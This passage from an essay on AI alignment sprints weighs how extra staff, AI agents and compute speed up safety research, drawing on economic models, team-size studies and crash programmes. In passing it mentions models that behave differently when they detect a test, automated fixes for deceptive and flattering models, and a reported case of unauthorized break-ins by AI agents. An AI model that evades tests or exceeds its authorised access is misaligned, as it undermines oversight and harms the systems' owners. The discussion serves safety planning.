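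The two versions disagree because computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, while experiments at the scale of the largest models became more expensive. The price of those experiments rose because the models grew faster than computing got cheaper. Companies shifted their spending towards computing as its price fell, as they would if it were a good substitute for researchers. They also spent a growing share of their money on the largest experiments as the price of those rose, as they would if they couldn't manage without them.

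The same purchases support either conclusion, and the data are too poor to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, so they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also less certain than it looks. They report that it came out on the side of substitutes in every check, but with a different way of calculating chip prices it was 0.89, slightly on the side of complements. They have left λ for later work and plan randomized trials to measure σ properly.

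A sprint may avoid much of this problem, because it moves chips along with people. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that normally spends 5 per cent of its compute on safety research, half on capabilities research and the rest on customers. Pausing capabilities research and moving its chips to safety would give safety research eleven times as much compute. The pause also stops the largest model from growing, so even in Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version all the extra compute goes into more experiments. If the developer also increased its safety staff elevenfold, the ratio of people to chips would stay the same and σ wouldn't matter, but σ would matter a great deal if it then started a hundred thousand agents on the same chips, because that would add labour without adding compute.

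Tadepalli uses σ in a similar way for tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. If AI can do half of the tasks in a research programme and the tasks can't replace one another at all, unlimited AI labour can at most double the research effort, as Amdahl's law predicts. At Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61, the limit is almost six times. The limit is higher because researchers can partly make up for a shortage of what only people can do with an abundance of everything else, for example by running many more tests when they have less human judgement about which ones to run. This substitution is risky in alignment because the extra tests can all share one flaw.

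### A ceiling on useful staff

In the standard model, a developer can reach any speed by adding enough staff, as long as λ is above zero. With λ = 0.4, the developer could fit a year's progress into ten minutes with about 600 billion times the staff, which is absurd. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also warns that these models may fail for extremely large amounts of labour, and that in them infinite labour would give infinite progress in finite time.

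In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this assumption is wrong in principle. The paper's example is a robot factory where engineers are trying to speed up production. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. Someone has to find a possible improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes in parallel, but someone would have to build it first.

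Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that helps people or agents divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. In Trammell's model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology that lets them work in parallel. Adding researchers beyond the number this technology can support does not increase useful effort.

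The implications for self-improving AI depend on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the standard models are right. If it rises more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation might make growth faster, but growth wouldn't keep accelerating.

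A sprint is over too soon for these long-run rates to matter much. The developer needs to know where the ceiling is on the first day. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to use them, which is encouraging for a developer that has been understaffed. But his judgement is based on historical conditions, which no longer apply to a developer that multiplies its researchers by a hundred within a few weeks. It would do better to build the tools for dividing up and checking work before the sprint starts, when the delay doesn't reduce its lead.

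AI agents could raise the ceiling considerably, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without any training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But copies also have the same blind spots, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Developers may eventually train agents to think more differently from one another than people do, but so far agents are much more alike than people are.

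Trammell also proposes an experiment to find the ceiling. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT (a small, freely available language model) more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. At some size, the extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work or get in the way. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how far that point moves. Fixing the time helps distinguish the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding further improvements, two effects that are mixed together in historical data.

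### Three companies with the same compute

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, estimate how far AI could speed up AI research by comparing three hypothetical companies. One has a week to do its research, another has a year and the third has fifty years, but all three can use the same total amount of computing.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
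|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company that has expanded rapidly | Like the best 100 in the world |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

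NormalCorp is a leading AI company a few years from now. AutomatedCorp is the same company once it has 200,000 AI researchers who match the best human researchers and think fifty times as fast. SlowCorp is the opposite case, a company whose people are fifty times too slow for its computers.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. They argue that if losing time, people and talent slows a company that much, gaining them should speed it up by a similar amount. They estimate that AutomatedCorp would move roughly ten or more times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20. Someone who thinks AutomatedCorp's many fast researchers would barely help would need to explain why SlowCorp would do so much worse than NormalCorp.

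They know that the comparison isn't perfectly symmetrical. Large groups waste more effort than small ones, so AutomatedCorp has fifty times NormalCorp's staff, while SlowCorp has a fifth of it. This is equivalent to a λ of 0.7 for the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and 0.3 for the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. A week is also awkward for people because they need some of it to get started. And losing the best few researchers may hurt a company more than making everyone else equally good would help.

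One reader objected that the number of large experiments may limit research, rather than the total amount of computing. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on the same issue, which is whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. The reader doubted that anyone could have discovered how to train models to reason or use tools by experimenting on a model as weak as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The reply was that a company with plenty of fast researchers could choose to work on smaller models and run many experiments close to that size. This would be harder for a company in an alignment sprint, because it has a particular model to make safe.

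Another reader pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, and nobody would know what to do with them. Companies have built their working methods around the present ratio of people to chips. If researchers' time had always been so scarce, companies would have automated far more of their experiments and learned to train models in a day, so SlowCorp's trouble comes partly from the suddenness of the change. I think this is right, and it makes SlowCorp weaker evidence about automation. But a sprint is also a sudden change, so a developer that gives its alignment teams eleven times the chips in a week will have some of the same trouble.

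#### The sprint as a hurried company

A sprint is also a mild case of SlowCorp in other ways. It concentrates people and chips in a short period, in the hope that they will achieve as much as they would over a longer one. Suppose a developer takes the staff and chips for a 24-month programme and uses them in six months, with four times as many of each at any one time. Even with no indivisible steps, it would make only 10 months' worth of progress if λ is 0.4, and 16 months' worth if λ is 0.7. To make the full 24 months' worth in six, it would need 32 times the original staff and chips if λ is 0.4, and seven times if λ is 0.7.

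Fast agents could reverse the comparison. Multiplying the number of researchers by n speeds up research by a factor of n^λ, but making every researcher v times as fast speeds it up by a factor of v, at least until the researchers have to wait for experiments. One reader worried that a thousand research groups would find the same twenty insights fifty times over, and thought this made a tenfold speedup more likely than a twentyfold one. A defender of the comparison answered that even with λ = 0.4, fifty times the workers would speed up research about fivefold, and AutomatedCorp's researchers also think fifty times as fast. The defender considered 0.4 about the harshest penalty they had come across. Sequeira and Neves's average of 0.2 is harsher still, and would reduce the contribution of the extra workers to a little over twofold, but it wouldn't change the gain from thinking faster.

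Adding teams to the 26-week sprint did not give any team more than three rounds. Building the tests and analysing the results took six of the eight weeks in each round. If agents did that work ten times as fast, a round would take 2.6 weeks and each team would get ten. With infinitely fast agents, each team would get 13, because training would still take two weeks. A developer choosing between running its agents faster and running more of them should usually choose speed when each step depends on the last, and more agents when it has a list of separate things to try.

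Greenblatt and Lifland's fiftyfold figure already includes a factor of three from agents working day and night. They also tell readers to ignore any advantage AutomatedCorp would have from running computations for years on end, since thinking faster doesn't make chips run faster. Agents in a sprint would have more time to think between experiments, but hardly any more time for the experiments themselves. One commenter guessed that the returns to thinking longer about an experiment diminish quickly, because researchers acquire most of their judgement from seeing how experiments turn out. If so, the agents would soon have to wait for results before they could make much more progress.

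### What carries over to alignment

Amdahl's law applies directly to alignment because it is only arithmetic about time. The economic estimates do not apply as directly, because they concern measurable improvements that add up, such as reductions in the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. Ten small gains in efficiency are worth about as much as one large one, but ten small gains in alignment may be worth very little if the model still has one serious fault that nobody has found. Researchers cannot estimate λ for alignment until they agree on what to count.

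Alignment may also use its inputs in different proportions. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect plentiful AI labour to most speed up fields like mathematics and computer science, where people can make progress by reasoning or simulation, and to help less where experiments are slow or expensive. Alignment involves both kinds of work. Theory is closer to mathematics, while retraining a large model is closer to experimental work, so σ and the two weeks of training matter more there.

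The economics of parallel research offers some advice that doesn't depend on knowing λ. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a study of research for the US Air Force, concluded that running competing projects side by side may be most efficient in the early, cheaper stages of development. A developer could follow this by trying many fixes on small models at the start of a sprint, then retraining its largest model with the best two or three. This would save compute, but only if the small models also have the fault being fixed.

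Gan's model is the closest to a formula for a sprint. It models safety research directly and measures its output by how much it reduces the monthly risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI. Knowledge grows faster when a company gives safety a larger share of its compute, but the share can't exceed 100 per cent, so progress has a maximum speed, the kind of limit Trammell thinks the other models lack. In Gan's main scenario, a company that puts all its compute into safety, including the chips that serve its customers, halves the risk every 2.9 months. Six months at that rate would cut the risk to about a quarter. Bringing the risk from the final, most capable AI model down to the proposed limit takes a 57-fold reduction, or more than 17 months at full effort.

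The company can do some of this after the pause. Gan allows 30 months in total, 18 for normal development and 12 for the lead. Because the supply of chips keeps growing during the pause, the company can then repeat its original development schedule with a smaller share of the chips and leave more for safety. In this scenario, under the policy that requires customers to give up the least, the company spends 7.5 months on safety alone before resuming development.

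Gan took the numbers from other people's judgements about AI risk, and stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, six months of full effort would halve the risk only once, and no division of the compute could meet the limit within the 30 months.

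## What happened when other projects added people to save time

Gan had to guess how productive safety research would be, because no developer has yet run a full alignment sprint. But managers in other fields have often added people to projects to finish them sooner, and some of those projects are well documented. Software projects have been studied most thoroughly, and adding people to them late has a bad reputation. The two crash programmes that produced the atomic bomb and the Covid-19 vaccines are the most encouraging examples.

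### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he concluded from the experience that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". He gave three reasons. First, the people already doing the work have to train the newcomers. Second, communication grows faster than staff, because a team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk. Going from ten people to thirty triples the staff but raises the number of pairs from 45 to 435. Third, some tasks can't be split. Brooks's example was pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are involved.

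The time spent on communication grows quickly if everyone talks to everyone. Suppose that keeping up with each colleague takes one per cent of a person's time. Ten people then do the work of 9.1, and thirty do the work of 21.3. Output peaks at around fifty people, and a hundred do the work of one, because each of them spends 99 per cent of the week on the other 99. Real organisations avoid this by dividing into groups that mostly work separately. AI coding agents may do something similar. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), their messages grew with the square of team size only up to a point.

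The encyclopedia article *Brooks's law* says Brooks himself called the law an "outrageous oversimplification". Managers often ignore it. Steve McConnell's *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (1999) cites a British study of software projects that overran their schedule or budget by more than 30 per cent, in which about half of the managers had tried adding staff. A critic writing in Communications of the ACM (2019) points out that the law covers only projects that are already late, and thinks a competent manager can rescue even some of those with a bigger team. A sprint adds its people on the first day, which gives them more time to become useful than late additions usually get, but they still have to become useful soon enough to help before its fixed end date.

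In the 1980s Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick built a computer model with more than a hundred causal links between hiring, training, programming, testing and planning. *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) varied how often people left a simulated project, how fast it replaced them and how long the replacements took to learn the job. These factors could increase the project's duration and cost by 40 per cent or more. When Abdel-Hamid and Madnick added people to a late simulated project, it always cost more but did not always finish later. *Brooks' Law Revisited* (1999) reached the same conclusion using a separate simulation.

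That is better news for a sprint than Brooks's version, since a developer with a six-month lead will gladly pay more to finish earlier. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because a simulation's results depend on the training times and communication losses its builders assumed, and those could be quite different for alignment.

### Ten experts and twenty newcomers

The effect of adding people depends heavily on training time. For example, suppose twenty newcomers join ten full-time experts, and for three months the newcomers produce nothing and each take up a quarter of an expert's time. Teaching them uses the equivalent of five experts, so the team's output falls from ten person-months of work a month to five during that period.

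After three months, the enlarged team has done 15 person-months of work, while the ten experts working alone would have done 30. From then on, all thirty people are productive, and the enlarged team catches up at 3.75 months. After six months, it has done 105 person-months of work, compared with 60 for the ten experts alone.

The break-even date doesn't depend on the number of newcomers. Each one takes up a quarter of an expert's time for three months, or 0.75 person-months, and then adds one person-month of work a month. In general, if training each newcomer takes r months and a fraction a of an expert's time, the team breaks even after r(1 + a) months. With one month of training instead of three, that would be about five weeks. Having forty newcomers instead of twenty wouldn't change the date, but the ten experts would do nothing except teach for the first three months.

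Counting person-months hides the delays that teaching newcomers can cause. Suppose other work depends on a four-month task that only an expert can do. If teaching cuts the expert's speed in half for the first three months, the expert completes a month and a half of the task in that time and finishes after five and a half months. The newcomers may have done a great deal by then, but the work that depends on the expert's task still starts six weeks late. A developer could avoid this by exempting a few people from teaching, as long as it knows in advance which tasks are on the critical path. It could also train people before the sprint starts, although they can't become familiar with a new AI model before it exists.

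Once the training is over, time spent on coordination reduces the gain. If meetings, reviews and misunderstandings take up half of everyone's time in the team of thirty, it does 15 person-months of work a month and only just catches up with the ten experts at the end of a six-month sprint. If they take up two thirds, the thirty people get no more done each month than the ten, and the team never makes up for the three months of training.

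### What open-source projects show

Open-source software is convenient to study because the full history of every change is public. *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2015) examines 58 open-source projects with more than 580,000 commits (saved batches of changes) by over 30,000 developers. It counts everyone who contributed in the previous 295 days as part of the team, because a developer who has been inactive for that long has less than a one in ten chance of coming back. It measures each week's output by the number of characters changed. In all 58 projects, the average developer produced less as the team grew. The paper also describes an earlier study of more than 4,000 industrial projects, in which doubling the team did not halve the time.

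The size of the effect depends on who counts as a team member. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) reports that among developers active in a given week, code per person fell with team size n as n^−0.36, and commits per person as n^−0.24. If everyone on a team is active every week, as in a company, total output grows as n^0.64 or n^0.76, with exponents close to the λ of 0.7 in several of the models of AI progress. Measured against everyone on the roster, code per person fell as n^−0.86, so total output grew only as n^0.14. The difference arises because big open-source projects have many members who rarely contribute. The first pair of figures is probably the better guide to a sprint, where paid staff work every week. Neither set of figures predicts a particular team's output well, since team size explained at most 16 per cent of the variation in output per active developer.

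#### The opposite result

A year before Scholtes's study appeared, Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) reported in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?* that larger teams produced more per person. They compared the number of active developers with the number of commits in each five-day period in 164 open-source projects. On average, output grew as the number of developers to the power 4/3, so doubling the group multiplied its output by about 2.5.

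They offer two explanations. One is that contributions prompt further contributions, as when one person fixes a bug in another's new feature. The other is that a few people do most of the work. If individual output varies enough, a group's total depends mainly on its most productive member, and a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional. Under this second explanation, nobody becomes more productive by joining a larger group. A developer that already employs its best alignment researchers and fills up the team with whoever is available shouldn't expect to benefit from the second effect.

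Another, more mundane possibility is that volunteers turn up when there is a lot to do, such as before a release, and those who are already there also work harder in those weeks. That alone would make output rise faster than the number of active developers. Managers who assign two hundred people to alignment don't get this effect.

Sornette and colleagues found that the advantage weakened with group size and was mostly confined to projects with no more than 30 to 40 developers. They also acknowledge that they studied successful projects, which may have succeeded because their contributors spurred one another on.

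Both groups suspected that they disagreed because they had chosen different kinds of projects. Scholtes had deliberately taken projects with more than 50 contributors, while most of Sornette's had fewer. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, checked this by applying each method to the other group's projects. With Sornette's method, 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects showed rising returns. With Scholtes's method, 130 of the 159 projects that Gut and Goldman could trace from Sornette's sample showed falling returns, so most of the disagreement came from the methods.

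Each method had a fault that favoured the result it gave. Sornette's method excluded any period in which the relationship between team size and output was not statistically significant, which removed many of the weak relationships. Scholtes's method included the first days of each project, when one or two people often upload a lot of code written elsewhere, so tiny teams looked very productive. After Gut and Goldman corrected both faults, Sornette's method still found rising returns in 85 per cent of all the projects and Scholtes's in 37 per cent. I don't think anyone should put much weight on a λ from either study.

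#### A better sample

*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) is the most careful study so far. Small projects far outnumber large ones, so the researchers sampled 201 projects evenly across the range of team sizes, from two people to 1,711. They also removed the largest uploads, and tried eight measures of output, including lines of code and the complexity of what the code does. Doubling the team reduced output per person by 22 to 30 per cent, holding constant how many colleagues' code each developer edited and what share of the editing was to other people's code. Developers who mostly edited other people's code got much less done, which suggests a large team should give each person a part of the work to own.

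A loss of 22 to 30 per cent per doubling means that a doubled team does 1.4 to 1.56 times as much, or a λ of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. Ten times the staff would do three to four times as much. If this held for the divisible part of the earlier 24-month programme, tenfold staffing would cut the whole programme to between 11 and 13 months. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) presents a theoretical model that gives a similar value for a different reason. In the model, researchers in a larger field spend more of their time catching up with others' findings, so the speed of progress grows only as the square root of the number of researchers.

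If the ten experts and twenty newcomers had the losses that Gote and colleagues found, the team of thirty would produce 17 to 20 person-months of work a month once trained.

| Time since the newcomers joined | Ten experts alone | Thirty people, no coordination losses | Thirty people, losses as in Gote and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 person-months | 15 | 15 |
| 6 months | 60 | 105 | 66 to 76 |
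| 12 months | 120 | 285 | 168 to 197 |
| Break-even | – | 3.75 months | 4.5 to 5.1 months |

Tripling its staff for a six-month sprint would get the developer only 10 to 26 per cent more work done. With a four-month lead, it would do better by keeping only the ten experts. If the newcomers needed just one month of training, the enlarged team would do 90 to 106 person-months of work in six months even with these losses, so shortening the training would help more than almost anything else the developer could do.

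These studies don't confirm Brooks's law, although people often cite them as if they did. A team that doubles in size and loses 30 per cent of its output per person still does 40 per cent more work. Adding people delays a project only if total output falls, and in these studies it normally doesn't, at least once people know what they are doing. The law is still a warning about the first few months, and a sprint lasts no longer than that.

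Code changes are also an imperfect measure of progress, because changing more characters doesn't necessarily bring a project closer to being finished. And none of these researchers tested the effect by adding people to some projects and not to others. *Faster alone vs. further together* (Coles, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026), a study of actual research under time pressure, has similar problems. It covers 1.5 million papers that responded to 25 sudden crises, from Hurricane Katrina to the release of ChatGPT. Researchers working alone published about 100 days sooner than teams, and almost all of that difference was between working alone and working in a small team. Team papers got far more citations. But people working alone may choose papers that one person can write quickly, such as commentaries, and team size ranked only eleventh of 13 characteristics as a predictor of speed.

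### When to try several things at once

All of these studies concern people working on one project. A developer can also split its staff between rival approaches, which need much less coordination. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011), the economist F. M. Scherer, who began studying weapons development around 1960, compares trying approaches side by side with trying them one after another. He starts from an example by Nelson, the economist who had recommended competing projects for the early stages of military research.

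An air force wants a new fighter. Building and flying a prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million. The design has a 40 per cent chance of being good, in which case it needs another 20 months and $50 million. A poor design will also work eventually, but it needs another 50 months and $100 million. The more prototypes the air force builds at once, the more likely it is that at least one is good.

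| Strategy | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 58 months | $90 million |
| Two at once | 50.8 months | $88 million |
| Five at once | 42.3 months | $104 million |
| Up to three, one after another | 65.7 months | $80 million |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second often saves the air force from developing a poor design. Beyond that, each additional prototype saves less time for more money. The average can't fall below 40 months however many prototypes the air force builds, because even a good design takes 20 months to test and 20 more to develop. Trying designs one at a time is slowest but cheapest, because the air force stops building prototypes as soon as it has a good one.

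Scherer finds that running trials side by side becomes more attractive as success becomes more valuable and as each trial becomes less likely to succeed. Both conditions apply to a sprint. Running trials in sequence becomes more attractive when researchers learn from each trial how to do the next one better, as they often do from failed fixes in a sprint. In one of Scherer's calculations, each approach has only a one per cent chance of working and researchers learn nothing from failures. Even so, planning for two rounds is considerably more profitable than planning for one, while a third and fourth round add little. The best one-round plan tries 108 approaches and has a 66 per cent chance of success. The best two-round plan tries up to 174 and has an 83 per cent chance, but it takes 1.42 years on average instead of one.

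Part of the advantage of waiting is that if the first round succeeds, nobody has to pay for the second. This matters much less in a sprint, because the developer already employs the researchers and owns the chips, and it can't recover a week in which they sit idle. The developer therefore has less reason than Scherer's decision-maker to start small. It should use all of its capacity in every round, and choose the second round's approaches based on the first round's results.

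Like the earlier example of sixty separate bets, the calculation assumes that the approaches are independent. Scherer notes that a single organisation may favour certain broad approaches, so that its trials duplicate one another.

### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb programme is a famous case of parallel paths. A bomb needed either uranium enriched in its rare light isotope or plutonium, which doesn't occur in useful amounts in nature. In 1942 nobody knew how to make enough of either. According to Scherer, the authorities supported five methods, expecting each to cost about $100 million, and took four to production.

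It was just as well that they did, because their ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. At the end of 1941 centrifuge separation was one of the two most promising methods, but it proved unmanageable, and the authorities cancelled the plant in November 1942. If they had backed only centrifuges, they would have had to start again after almost a year. The methods were also more useful together than apart, although nobody had planned them as successive stages when choosing them. Gaseous diffusion partially enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and electromagnetic separation then enriched it further.

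At its peak the programme employed about 125,000 people, most of whom built and ran factories, the kind of work where extra people help most. The laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, was far smaller, and its work in 1944 is a closer parallel to an alignment sprint.

Los Alamos had planned to use a gun for both uranium and plutonium, firing one piece into another to start the chain reaction. In the spring of 1944, a group led by the physicist Emilio Segrè received the first plutonium from a reactor at Oak Ridge. It gave off far more stray neutrons than earlier samples made in a cyclotron. A gun would have been too slow for it, because the neutrons would have started the reaction before the pieces came together and the bomb would have fizzled. More staff could not have produced this measurement much earlier, because the reactor had only started running in November 1943.

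In July Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, gave up on the plutonium gun. The alternative was implosion, in which explosives all around a ball of plutonium squeeze it until it reacts. In August he reorganised most of the laboratory around this problem, creating one division for the explosives and another for the physics of the bomb. The teams worked in parallel on several ways of observing a test implosion, including X-rays, high-speed photography and radioactive sources inside the metal. Recruits kept arriving, many of them soldiers with technical training.

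The reorganisation worked, and about eleven months later, on 16 July 1945, the laboratory exploded an implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert. This is probably the best precedent for successfully moving a research staff onto a new problem in a few weeks. However, eleven months is about the longest lead that sprint plans assume, and Los Alamos already had some work to build on. Seth Neddermeyer, a physicist there, had been studying implosion with a small group since 1943, when most colleagues thought the gun would be enough. Without that group, the others would have spent part of the eleven months on early failures it had already been through. Work on the uranium gun also continued, so the programme would have had a bomb even if implosion had failed.

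### Covid-19 vaccines

Before 2020, the fastest vaccine to develop was the mumps vaccine, which took about four years in the 1960s. The first Covid-19 vaccines took eleven months. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus around 11 January 2020. Two days later Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the design of their vaccine. They gave it to the first volunteer on 16 March and began the final, large trial on 27 July, the same day Pfizer and BioNTech began theirs. The United States authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

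Designing the vaccine took two days, and nearly all the rest of the year went to testing whether it was safe and effective and making enough of it. Much of the time saved came from overlapping steps that companies normally take one after another. Developers ran animal studies alongside the first human trials, combined trial phases, and sent regulators their data as it came in. Governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, backed six candidates based on three technologies. Overlapping steps wastes a lot of money if the vaccine fails, but it doesn't require anyone to learn faster.

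The two-day design depended on decades of earlier work. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to alter messenger RNA, the genetic instructions in these vaccines, so that it didn't provoke a damaging immune reaction. Other researchers had developed tiny fat particles to carry RNA into cells, and an approved drug had used them since 2018. A third group, studying the related coronavirus MERS, had worked out how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise. If the pandemic had come in 2005, no amount of money would have produced these vaccines within a year.

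Some of the waits remained. Moderna's volunteers had to wait four weeks between doses, and then for their immune systems to respond. The trial could end only once enough people had caught the disease to compare the vaccinated group with the placebo group. Money shortened this last wait by paying for more volunteers, because infections accumulate faster in a larger group. Moderna recruited 30,000. But some side effects take weeks to appear no matter how many volunteers there are, and the American regulator wanted half of the volunteers followed for at least two months after their last dose. Even if Moderna had given all 30,000 their first dose on 27 July, those two months would have lasted until late October.

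Regulators could have shortened some of this by accepting more risk. They could have asked for only one month of follow-up, or allowed researchers to infect volunteers deliberately, as a small British study did in 2021. A developer in a sprint can shorten its waits in the same way, for instance by watching a retrained model for two weeks instead of six. This would save calendar time but give up some of the evidence the sprint was supposed to produce.

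The best-known vaccines also passed their large trials at the first attempt. Sanofi and GSK, which had another of the six American-backed candidates, announced in December 2020 that it produced too weak a response in older people, partly because volunteers had received less of the active ingredient than intended. They reformulated it and began its next large trial in May 2021. The failure delayed them by about five months despite government money, experienced staff and a well-understood technology, and a six-month sprint has room for only one delay of that length.

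### Clear tests and forgotten failures

In both programmes people knew what success would look like. A bomb either explodes or it doesn't, and a vaccine trial compares the number of sick people in two groups. This is part of why parallel effort worked so well, since managers could start many projects and rely on the results to decide which to keep. Alignment researchers often can't rely on test results in this way because a model, unlike plutonium, may behave differently when it detects a test.

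Suppose a developer tries sixty fixes at once, one of which works, and its test wrongly passes one useless fix in twenty. About three useless fixes will pass along with the good one, so a single round cuts sixty candidates to about four. The developer still has to find out which of the four works, and more teams won't help with that if it has no other test.

The two programmes also had most of their ideas before they started. Physicists had discovered fission in 1938, several years before the army took over, and the RNA researchers had been at work for much longer. The parts of alignment in a similar state are those where a method exists and someone has to apply it on a large scale. For those, eleven months from reorganisation to working result looks like a reasonable precedent, though it is only one case and perhaps an unusually good one.

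It is hard to say how unusual successful crash programmes are, because people write far fewer books about the ones that failed. In 1984 Margaret Heckler, the American health secretary, hoped to have a vaccine against the virus that causes AIDS ready for testing in about two years. Researchers have since had billions of dollars and tried many approaches in parallel, but large trials were still failing in 2023. The United States also spent 15 years and about a billion dollars trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. A list of crash programmes drawn up before anyone knew how they would end would give a much better idea of the odds, but I don't know of one. Without it, a developer can learn from the Manhattan Project and the Covid-19 vaccines how a successful sprint might go, but very little about how likely a sprint is to succeed.

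## How long alignment experiments take and how long it takes to learn a new model

The Covid-19 vaccine trials included waits that money couldn't shorten, such as the two months of follow-up after the last dose. Alignment experiments also involve waits, from an hour or two for the quickest to more than a month for the slowest. A six-month sprint therefore has time for thousands of rounds of some kinds of research but only a few of others.

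### From half an hour to several weeks

Running a behavioural test usually takes less time than building it. Researchers can run all the simulated assignments at the same time, so the test takes about as long as its longest assignment. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that it had used Bloom, a tool in which AI writes and grades the tests, to design, refine and generate tests for four kinds of misbehaviour in a few days. The three weeks allowed for one test in the 26-week example may still be realistic if researchers need to keep a recent model from recognising that it is being tested.

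Retraining a small model is almost as quick. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents retrain small open models to remove faults such as deception and flattery. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, and on deception they tested 163 methods. If they used the full 48 hours, each agent finished a method about every hour and a half, three times as long as the training took. The agents spent the rest of the time reading earlier results, writing a proposal and its code, and waiting for approval and scores.

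Even when training runs are short, people can be slow between them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose models small enough to retrain in under two hours, but two of the researchers still spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand.

Experiments on larger models needn't take much longer if the change is small. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 search for training data to improve an early checkpoint (a saved, unfinished version) of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. That averages about one every 70 minutes, though each took longer if several ran at once. To keep the rounds short, the researchers let Sonnet change only the training data, not the training method, and the winning set had just 2,400 examples. The experiment didn't test whether the improvement would survive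 extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer would want to know that before relying on the fix, and testing it could take far longer than each round did.

Other faults appear only after an agent has worked for a day or more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the unauthorized break-ins by Claude models that the company disclosed in July. The runs in which they happened each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A reasonable guess for a round is three days, including time to set up such runs and read the records.

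Pretraining a frontier model takes the longest. Leading developers seldom publish the length of their runs, but in 2024 Meta described a 54-day stretch of pretraining for its largest Llama 3 model, and DeepSeek pretrained V3 in just under two months. An alignment team would need a run like this to find out, for example, whether removing certain documents from the pretraining data makes the finished model behave better.

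| Experiment | Time per round | Rounds in sequence in 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a small model | 2 hours | 2,160 |
| A search for better training data for a near-frontier checkpoint | 60 hours | 72 |
| A test in which agents work for a day or more | 3 days | 60 |
| A large training run | 6 weeks | 4 |
| Pretraining as long as the stretch Meta described | 54 days | 3 |

The figure of 2,160 assumes that each round starts as soon as the last one ends, day or night. AI agents can work like that. If a person has to review each result before the next round, and does so once every working day, the sprint has time for only about 128 rounds, even if training takes half an hour instead of two hours.

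### Why extra chips add branches more easily than rounds

Spare chips can always run more experiments in parallel, but making one experiment finish sooner is harder because training steps must run in order. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples, and the training program then adjusts the weights slightly. The next step starts from the adjusted weights.

Extra chips can process a larger batch in the same time. This gives a more reliable estimate of how to adjust the weights, so the model needs fewer steps. But once the estimate is good, making it better hardly helps. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues described the trade-off in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) with the equation

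(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

where S is the number of steps a model needs to reach a given level of performance, and E is the number of examples it processes on the way. Smin is the smallest number of steps that could ever be enough, which would require enormous batches. Emin is the smallest number of examples, which would require tiny ones. The ratio Emin/Smin is the critical batch size. A run with batches of that size needs twice the minimum of both, since (2 − 1)(2 − 1) = 1.

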